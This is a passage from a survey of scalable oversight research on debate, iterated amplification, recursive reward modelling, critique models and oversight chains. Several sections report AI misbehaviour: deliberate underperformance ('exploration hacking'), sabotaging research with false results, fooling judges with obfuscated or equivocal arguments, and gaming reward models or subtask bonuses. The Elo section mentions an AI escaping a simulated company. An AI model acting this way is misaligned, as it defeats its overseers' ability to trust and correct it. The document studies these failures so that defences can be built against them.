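One reward model learned from these labels and another from final answers. For each of 500 competition problems, both models then picked the solution they rated highest out of 1,860 attempts. The model trained on steps picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time and the one trained on final answers 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models under matched conditions, and step feedback still did better.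 These tests measured how well a reward model picks among finished solutions, not what happens when a solver trains against it and begins to produce steps that only seem right.

Two design choices in that work reduce the problems with step verdicts. The reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. Ten steps at 99% score 0.90, but if one drops to 10%, the score falls to 0.09. Padding a solution with obvious steps can't raise the product, and sound steps can't make up for a false one. To choose which solutions to label, the researchers also looked for wrong ones that the current reward model scored highly. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Choosing questions in light of earlier answers therefore saved human effort, as it does in theory. Even so, Kirchner and colleagues describe human supervision of steps as expensive.

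In one of their maths experiments, Kenton and colleagues had the solver write short numbered steps, hoping that the judge would find them easier to check one by one, but the judge still gave a single verdict. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format diverted the solver's effort from the mathematics.

Proofs need step-by-step judgement more than calculations do, because a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while listing faults that did not exist.

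Their remedy was to criticise the criticism. Another model, the meta-verifier, reads the proof and the verifier's report, then judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. Leaving aside a check on format, the verifier's reward becomes:

reward = accuracy of the score × quality of the report

If a verifier correctly gives a flawed proof 0 but invents the flaw, its score is perfectly accurate, but its report quality is zero, which reduces the whole reward to zero. With this change, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, so some of the rise could come from reports that it rated highly even though they were untrue.

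The arrangement is strictly sequential, but it saves human time because experts only have to score proofs and reports to start the process. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human labels on new proofs with repeated runs of the verifier, using the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it found. A model trained to write proofs against this verifier reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Iterated amplification gives the model more feedback on each step, because it provides a target answer for each subquestion as well as a verdict.

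### What a safety case would require

In a safety case, a developer explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each claim. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. Its example is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, then returns a paper that would have taken a person a week or two. The risk is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

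Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers except in a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the system is in use.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

The evidence for the first part is weak. Training normally stops when rewards level off, but they could also level off because a model is holding back, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater could avoid ever trying a strong argument that it doesn't want training to reinforce. In their maths experiments, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different stages of training and saw no consistent progress in either role after about 40% of the run. A developer would see the same result whether both had found their best strategies or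 either had settled for a poorer one.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for this, such as freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't avoiding better play. They say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee of this kind. A guarantee would also be of little use with a bad judge, because a model that explored more thoroughly would find more ways to fool the judge.

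For the second part, the sketch compares debate with the full checking process it is meant to shorten, in which a person judges the end of every possible branch of argument. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full process, and that those answers are mostly true. The first claim fails if a debater can win with obfuscated arguments, so the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires arguments to be stable. The second can fail even if every human judgement is right, because a dishonest debater might use one word in two senses in different branches, and people who each see only one branch would not notice.

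Training has to continue after the system goes into use, because new tasks may change how it behaves. In the sketch, every answer and action goes to debate, and the system is updated at regular intervals. This makes sense only if little can go wrong between updates. If one bad decision can waste at most a day of work and the system makes 50 decisions between updates, it can waste at most 50 days of work in that time. The argument would not apply if one decision could release a dangerous program.

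The developer checks finished papers more strictly, using a paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, it has a one in 1,000 chance of passing three. Repeating the debate doesn't help if false papers pass because human judges share a misconception.

The same problem makes the human answers one of the hardest parts of the case. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but not consistent ones. Because people can't judge every debate, the sketch also uses a model that imitates human judges. The developer must show both that people rarely make consistent mistakes on the questions they receive and that the model copies them faithfully. Researchers can compare people's judgements with known answers in mathematics, but in other subjects they can only look for biases they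 already know about.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that people and models may respond differently to the same debates. The study tested 507 people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with groups chosen so that about half of the people started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who used a model in place of people would have to check both that its answers were similar to theirs overall and that debate changed its answers when it changed theirs.

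The human result also falls far short of what the safety case requires. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, while none of the methods for combining model judges helped significantly. These people had to judge a whole debate on an unfamiliar subject, whereas the safety case relies on judging only small questions at the end of an argument. People may be much more accurate on those, but the developer would have to measure their accuracy on the questions that come up in training.

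## Iterated amplification: building the feedback from answers to subquestions

In iterated amplification, a person combines the model's answers to easier subquestions, and the model trains on the result.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement may be far from the best choice, and seeing how a design turns out takes ten years per example. With amplification, the person can ask copies of the model to compare the designs' costs, estimate how well each serves different groups, and look for risks. The person then decides how much each consideration matters, so the model learns the person's values along with the facts.

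### The training loop

Call the person H and the model X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question Q and asks X a subquestion, Q₁. After seeing the answer, A₁, H asks another, and so on up to a fixed number, k. H then answers Q, and the system records every choice H made.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate H by predicting each subquestion and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
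4. X trains on these questions and answers, learning to give each answer directly.

The imitator, H′, saves human time because it has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions themselves. But H can't supply all the examples at the start, because X's answers change as it improves and H′ has to learn how a person would respond to the new ones.

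The model X has to learn easy questions before hard ones. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned those answers, H can combine them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns too. If each stage doubles the number of steps X can handle, ten stages take it from one step to 1,024.

There is also an order within each question, because H may choose the second subquestion after seeing the first answer.

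### One question asked two ways

Suppose an office has 64 people, and each person passes every letter they get to the same colleague each time. A letter starts with person 5, and H wants to know who has it after four passes. X can already work out who will have any letter after two passes, and takes a minute to answer.

H doesn't know who will have the letter halfway, so if H has to send all the subquestions at once, H asks about all 64 people. A minute later, H looks up person 5 in the answers and finds that the letter goes to person 17, then looks up person 17 and finds that it goes to person 40.

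If H can wait, H asks only about person 5, learns that the letter goes to person 17, and then asks about person 17.

| | All at once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 64 | 2 |
| Waiting time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Chance of success with only two calls | About 1 in 64, by guessing who has the letter halfway | Certain, if the model's answers are right |

A fixed list is even less useful when the first question is open-ended, such as "What is the biggest risk in this transit design?" But if H wants to know how many letters two departments sent in total, neither count depends on the other, so H can ask for both at once. This still takes two calls but halves the wait.

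Training also reduces the number of sequential steps needed to answer a question. Following a letter through 32 passes takes 32 lookups in a row if each lookup covers only one pass. Once X has learned to follow 16 passes, H needs two calls.

### Experiments with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computing tasks. A hard-coded program stood in for the person, and the imitator learned from it. The model received all the facts for each problem, while the program could look up only a few at a time, much like a person who can't read a whole document.

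| Task | Does a later subquestion depend on an earlier answer? | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an item through up to 63 passes | Yes | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable defined in terms of other variables | Partly | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | Yes | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Yes | 24,000 |
| Add up all the entries that match a pattern | No | 10,000 |

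In the network task, subquestions can improve a poor answer as well as divide up the work. To find the first step of the shortest route, the program gets one suggestion from the model and a second either from the model or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It then asks the model how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one.

The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than with ordinary supervised training on correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question because it produced its own training answers, but a second machine did this in parallel, so training took no longer. Supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, hundreds of times the number of calls amplification made to the program.

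The trained model was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. Each extra level of subquestions also made the answers slightly less accurate, because several sub-answers all had to be right.

No person split a question or judged an answer in these experiments, and every task had an exact solution. Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate how people do it. They also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

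### Recursion and alternation

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. They divide amplification into three jobs: answering questions, proposing subquestions and combining the sub-answers. The answerer resembles a debater and the combiner resembles the judge. The model that proposes subquestions has no exact counterpart, because it learns by copying the subquestions people ask, whereas a debater learns by trying to beat an opponent.

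The problems that turn-taking debate can settle form the class PSPACE. Debate matches a description of this class in terms of alternating moves. Amplification matches an equivalent description in terms of recursion to a polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller parts.

When Alice and Bob debated the number of primes from 0 to 63, the judge tested only one number. In a full recursion, the person asks for the count in each half of the range and adds the two counts, and each half is split again in the same way until all 64 numbers have been tested. This doesn't require an opponent who knows where the error is. Amplification avoids running the full recursion for every question because the model has already learned to count the primes in each half.

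Debate gives feedback on the whole game, whereas amplification gives the model a target answer for each question it trains on, including subquestions of harder questions. Amplification's feedback is more detailed but not necessarily more accurate, since the targets depend on the model's own earlier answers.

Debate can do more than amplification in a few steps. Suppose a person wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations but can compare only two at a time. In a debate, Alice names the one she claims is best and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements are enough. In amplification, the person asks for the best destination in each half of the list and compares the two answers. Each half is split again in the same way, which takes ten levels in total. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could match debate if designers trained the questioner to expose inconsistencies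 in the answers, as an opponent would. Without that change, amplification relies on people to think of questions that would catch a false answer.

### People who each see only a small part

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran tests with people to see whether groups can solve hard problems piece by piece. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 assistants, each equally capable and also limited to 15 minutes. If every assistant had another 100, there would be 10,000 people at the next level. The thought experiment is about whether any questions would still be out of reach.

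In 2018, Ought (2018) tried passing a problem along a chain and splitting it into a tree:

| | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mathematical programming puzzles | Mostly reading questions from a US university entrance exam |
| Limit per contribution | Ten minutes | Usually 90 seconds |
| Total time | 47 hours on 40 problems | About 50 hours, including discussion |
| Time for one person working alone | 20 to 90 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes |
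| Result | Four problems solved | A few solved; each needed at least one to two hours |

People in the chain could read everything their predecessors had left, but reading it sometimes took the whole ten minutes. One participant, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step. The same person made progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a problem, and none of them fixed an error that was confined to one line of code.

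The low success rate doesn't show that chains can't work. The 281 turns averaged only seven per problem, or 70 minutes, about as long as one person might need without catching up on other people's notes. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. In the tree experiments, sessions lasted only an hour, less than most questions needed. Ought concluded that this way of working seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

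Ought then turned from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one and partly because the trees of subquestions were becoming enormous. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes an experiment in which a judge had to choose between an honest expert's account of a music review and a dishonest expert's. The judge could read no more than 650 characters and ask up to six questions. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and another judge chose between those answers in the same way.

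These trees also grew, and in an extreme case 22 people worked on 195 assignments over two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded by having the experts agree to explore a single path and concede the rest, which brought the method much closer to debate. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) next tested a version in which no judgement had to wait for another. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it, and wrote out the supporting subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes against them. Different people then judged one step each, seeing only that step and assuming that anything below it was true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

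| What people judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims with quotes, and the claim with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Under three other sets of rules, the full trees were 67%, 59% and 55% accurate. The results also don't show that adding subclaims was better than using quotes alone. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the full trees took about 32 judgements for each single-page review.

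Some mistakes came from cutting the text into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the evidence that they were older was scattered through the review. In another review, a paragraph describing a woman's run of bad luck made the film sound good only when read as a whole.

### Can every hard question be split?

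That paragraph illustrates the main objection to amplification, which is that some judgements depend on seeing everything together.

Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, the model can learn from the combined answer and the process can repeat. The copies also don't have to work at the same time, so they may be able to do tasks that are hard to divide among people working in parallel. Splitting serves only to produce training answers, so the trained model can learn to consider the whole problem at once instead of splitting it the way the person did.

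This is a good reply to the complaint that splitting is slow. It is less convincing when splitting loses information, because a model can't learn to recognise a review's tone from training answers that missed it. The combined answers also have to keep improving from round to round, and they will eventually stop improving if some part of a task never gets easier.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the objection more specific in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a developer who uses AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. Splitting this question produces smaller questions that still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. It also produces pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

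Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they will all miss the danger at least 10% of the time. A person who asks about each study separately may never notice the shared assumption. Asking in sequence could help, since the person could ask what one study assumes and then check the others for it. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be related even when no two of them are, so comparing them in pairs may not be enough.

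They still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but say it is unknown how often this is true in safety research. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem with debate in 2018. It can handle several lines of evidence if they combine in a way as simple as addition, but may not give the right result in general.

Other researchers have proposed different ways to divide the work. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people will struggle to split complex tasks and proposes training a model to do it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the task whole and divides supervision by expertise, with experts supplying labels that rule out answers. For example, a heart specialist might be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what the illness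 is. Several specialists could give such judgements at the same time.

### Models that delegate to copies of themselves

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 trained language models to split tasks and hand the parts to copies of themselves. Programs or other models supplied the feedback, so these experiments test delegation but not human supervision. Unlike models trained with iterated amplification, these models keep delegating after training instead of learning to answer directly.

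In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of model, those that could delegate and those trained to work alone. The tasks included a crafting game, in which a model might have to make an item's ingredients before the item itself, and web research, in which each search usually depended on what the previous one had found.

| | Crafting game, hardest tasks | Web research |
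|---|---|---|
| Success rate working alone | 20% | 24% |
| Success rate with delegation | 88% | 40% |
| Time working alone | 180 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Time with delegation | 73 seconds | 233 seconds |
| Share of subtasks run in parallel | 84% across all difficulty levels | 2% |

The times and step counts cover only tasks that both models solved. Delegation saved time when the copies could work in parallel, but it was 18 times slower when they had to work in sequence. It improved success rates in both cases, though the web research test had only 50 questions. Some of the improvement may come from doing more work, since the delegating model took nearly three times as many steps in the hardest crafting tasks and 23 times as many in web research.

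Gandhi and colleagues also compared feedback on each part with feedback on the whole task. In the crafting game, success reached 89% when each copy was rewarded for its own subtask, and 79% when every copy was rewarded for the overall result. But when the researchers added a bonus for the number of subtasks completed, the model created many easy, unnecessary ones and its success rate eventually collapsed. A bonus based on the share of subtasks completed avoided this.

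*Recursive Language Models* (2025) found that models often recovered from a poor first split of a problem, but that the first split still had an important effect on performance. Showing the models examples of good splits improved both. *LADDER* (2025) instead has a model write simpler versions of a maths problem and practise on them, with automatic checks on its answers.

A model that invents its own subtasks usually has no answer key for them. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write weighted success criteria before a copy starts each subtask, so that it can't adjust the criteria to fit the result. It then scores the copy's work against them. Before training, the model's criteria were of little use, and rewarding it for high scores could have taught it to write easy ones. To train it to write better criteria, the researchers have several copies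 attempt the same subtask, use a program or an outside judge to check which succeed, and reward criteria that rank the successes above the failures.

On average, this method beat earlier ways of training delegating models by 5.4 percentage points in the crafting game and 13.1 points on a second benchmark. Lyu and colleagues also reward the model for useful splits. When a task succeeds, each delegation earns a reward equal to the share of the smallest subtasks it led to, so one that led to six out of eight earns 0.75. When the task fails, delegations earn nothing. This reward added little when subtasks were nearly independent, but helped when they depended on one another.

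## Recursive reward modelling: training assistants before the task they help to judge

Unlike iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling only requires people to rate the model's work, with help from assistants trained earlier.

To train a reward model, which predicts human ratings, developers often show people two outputs and ask which is better. The reward model gives each output a score, r, and training adjusts the scores so that their differences predict people's choices:

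probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.1 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 75%. The agent then trains to get high scores. People rate only a sample of its outputs because the reward model scores the rest, but they have to keep rating new outputs as the agent changes. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze the reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its real game score fell sharply.

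### Judging a novel

Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write fantasy novels. Rating a novel properly means reading all of it, so the developer first trains assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also rate how well an assistant does them. The training might go like this:

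1. People read single chapters and rate the assistants' reports on them.
2. The assistants report on whole novels, people rate the novels with the help of these reports, and the novel-writing agent trains on the ratings.
3. The novel-writing agent helps people judge something harder, such as the plan for a ten-book series.

The second stage depends on the first because people use the assistants' reports to rate the novel. If the plot assistant hasn't learned its job, people will rate the novel based on a false account of the story. Within a stage, the assistants can work at the same time, because the grammar report doesn't depend on the character report. Leike and colleagues suggest that training every stage jointly may work better in practice, but even then, people can't rate novels well until the assistants produce good reports.

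The method assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this fails for a bare yes-or-no answer. To judge the answer "yes" to "Is this bridge safe?", a person has to work out whether the bridge is safe, which is the original task. Asking for an explanation usually helps because the person can check the reasons. Judging a result can also be harder than producing it when its effects are delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

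The assistants' reports also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the agent could get excellent ratings by copying a good novel. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what is missing.

### Summaries built from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of this at OpenAI. A program cut each book into about 200 short sections, and a version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarised each group, repeating this until one summary remained, usually at the fourth level. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries by the model. The lower-level summaries served as the assistants' reports,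 since they let people judge a summary of a long stretch of the book without reading that stretch.

| Job | Human time |
|---|---|
| Read a whole book | Over 12 hours |
| Then write a summary of it | Over 1 hour |
| Read one short section and write a summary | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of a section, with three comparisons per reading | 1.8 minutes |

Reading and summarising a whole book took people over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks, so in the time needed for 100,000 smaller tasks they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

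Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries got a 5 and over 5% got a 6, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Wu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ratings of whole books, because they thought it would be infeasible. The experiment shows how much time the staged method saved, but without that comparison it doesn't show whether the method made the ratings less accurate.

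Wu and colleagues began training with the opening sections of books, because people would have wasted their time judging higher-level summaries built on bad ones. Further training at the bottom level generally improved the summaries one level up. But training on all the levels worked no better than training on the first two, and the final version of the largest model was noticeably worse than the one before. They couldn't explain this decline, though they found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries were less coherent.

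Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against the text it directly summarised. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level would see only that report, so they would have to treat the proposal as part of the plot and might mark down a summary that left it out. Wu and colleagues say that letting labellers consult the original text might have helped, but doing so would have made the task harder, and the models could read only a limited amount at once.

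### Model-written critiques

An assistant can also help by pointing out faults, so that the rater checks a fault instead of having to find it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of stories and articles. Some people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Others looked for faults in them, either alone or with up to eight suggestions from a model.

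| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People found more faults and took only slightly longer, and the share of their criticisms that were invalid was not noticeably larger. The writers of the misleading summaries decided which criticisms were valid. In further tests, models could sometimes recognise a flawed answer without being able to say what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. The gap limits how much an assistant can help, because people can use only the faults it reports.

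McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, then trained a critic based on GPT-4 to find them. The critic caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although these reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

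The critic also reported more trivial or imaginary bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and removed the bad ones did better on this trade-off than the critic alone. Their reviews were also more thorough than those of contractors working without help.

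McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Contractors who read its critiques substantially lowered the ratings of 24% of the answers it flagged. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading a critique, because the first group included only flagged answers. It also doesn't show that all the lower ratings were right.

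McAleese and colleagues call critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling. They did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help would train a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues later found that adding a critic improved training in mathematics, but the judge was a model rather than a person.

### Evidence or a verdict

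By 2025, some AI raters were more accurate than the people they might assist. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind asked people and an AI rater with web search to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times. The researchers took its most common answer as its verdict, and the share of usable attempts that gave that answer as its confidence. When its confidence was 62% or lower, they used people's verdicts instead.

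| Source of the verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People helped overall because they were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was unsure. Their majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

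The researchers also tested what to show people before they judged the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were alone when it was wrong. Showing two reports with arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round simultaneous debate, neither raised nor lowered accuracy.

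People who see an AI's verdict before making their own judgment may copy it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to an assistant that gives a persuasive explanation, which could remove the benefit of involving people. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which having people decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced this problem. A developer can therefore let assistants search for evidence in advance but withhold their verdicts until the person has answered.

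In a later round, after many of the raters had practised, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether an assistant was still useful.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than the work itself, a critique of that critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and five sets of exam questions. Two people answered a question. Two others each compared the answers, explained which reasoning was better and gave an answer of their own. A fifth person then read everything and did the same for the two critiques.

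This takes about as much work as having five people answer the question separately, so Wen and colleagues compared the result with a majority vote of five answers:

| Questions | One answer | Majority of five answers | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Picture puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
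| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

The staged method did better on every set, but most of its advantage over a single answer came from using more people. Its lead over voting ranged from one question to about six, out of 64 in each set.

Each stage was quicker than the one before, so working in stages took less of people's time in total, but it took longer from start to finish than having everyone answer at once. In Chinese reading, people took 18 minutes on average to answer, 14 to write a critique and 10 to judge the critiques. The five people spent about 74 minutes between them, compared with 89 for five separate answers. But the stages took 42 minutes to produce a verdict, while five people working at once would finish in about 18.

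Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers and critiques written by AI models, on questions that the models answered better than the people did. On mathematics, people working alone were right 43.8% of the time. They were right 68.8% of the time after reading two answers from the larger model, and 70.3% after also reading its critiques. Another level of critiques lowered their accuracy to 65.6%, and this third level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. The researchers left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so the test didn't include mistakes that the model made every time. Further critiques from the same model are least likely to reveal those mistakes.

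### How long should the chain be?

In a longer chain, each system oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They measured skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

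chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer rated the same as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Engels and colleagues gave each model two more ratings in each of four games, one as overseer and one as opponent. They fitted lines for how the game ratings rose with the general rating. From these lines they estimated the overseer's chance of success, with the best number of steps, when the final opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

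| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates are also extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart in general ability.

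More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final opponent, and let n be the number of steps. Let a be the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general ability. A positive a means that the game is easier for the overseer. If general ability helps both roles equally, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

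[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D/n − a) ÷ 400))]ⁿ

With a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, for example:

| Steps | Overseer's rating in each game | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 behind | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | Level | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 133 ahead | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 ahead | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 240 ahead | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 320 ahead | 86.3% | 23.0% |

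Four steps are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. If the overseer has no advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success. With the same gap of 800 points, one step succeeds 0.99% of the time and two steps 0.83%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in this case. However short the steps are, the overseer has at most an even chance at each one, and it has to win them all.

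In the real games, general ability helped one role more than the other. Stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, so more steps were best for larger gaps. In the backdoor code game, stronger models improved much more as attackers than as overseers. Two steps were best for some moderate gaps, but a single step was best again for larger ones.

The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that an overseer can fully trust any system it has successfully overseen. The games were also much simpler than real oversight, and the opponents deceived only because the researchers prompted them to. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how often real oversight would fail. The relationship between advantage and chain length is more useful, because it suggests checking that an overseer can usually beat an equally capable opponent before adding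 more steps.

### Inherited blind spots

In recursive reward modelling, each assistant shapes the ratings that train the next, so the steps are unlikely to be independent. Wu and colleagues found that their summariser handled flashbacks badly. If people rated novels from its summaries, they might not learn that a flashback was confusing, and their ratings would then not train the novel-writing agent to fix it. If that agent later helped to judge a ten-book series, it might overlook the same fault.

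Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes would grow from stage to stage or whether training could correct them. They suggest using several assistants together, or training some to look for the others' mistakes. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which analyses groups of small language models, proposes adding a group of checkers at regular intervals along a chain. Having three models check the work after every ten steps adds roughly 30% more computation. In theory, this can keep the error rate from growing however long the chain is, if the checkers make fewer mistakes than have built up since the last check. The paper also recommends concentrating checks on the early stages, where catching a mistake prevents later stages from building on it.

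Checkers can correct a mistake only if they don't share it. Wen and colleagues tested this with language models on difficult questions. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time when it was given two wrong answers, 1.6% when given two wrong critiques, and 1.3% when given two wrong critiques of critiques. Even when one of the two answers was right, the model was right only 55.5% of the time.

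A person who rates the finished work directly doesn't inherit an assistant's blind spots. People have biases of their own, but a mistake in one rating doesn't change what the next rater sees. Direct rating fails when the work is too long or too difficult for the rater, as when contractors spent 50 minutes looking for bugs and still missed them.

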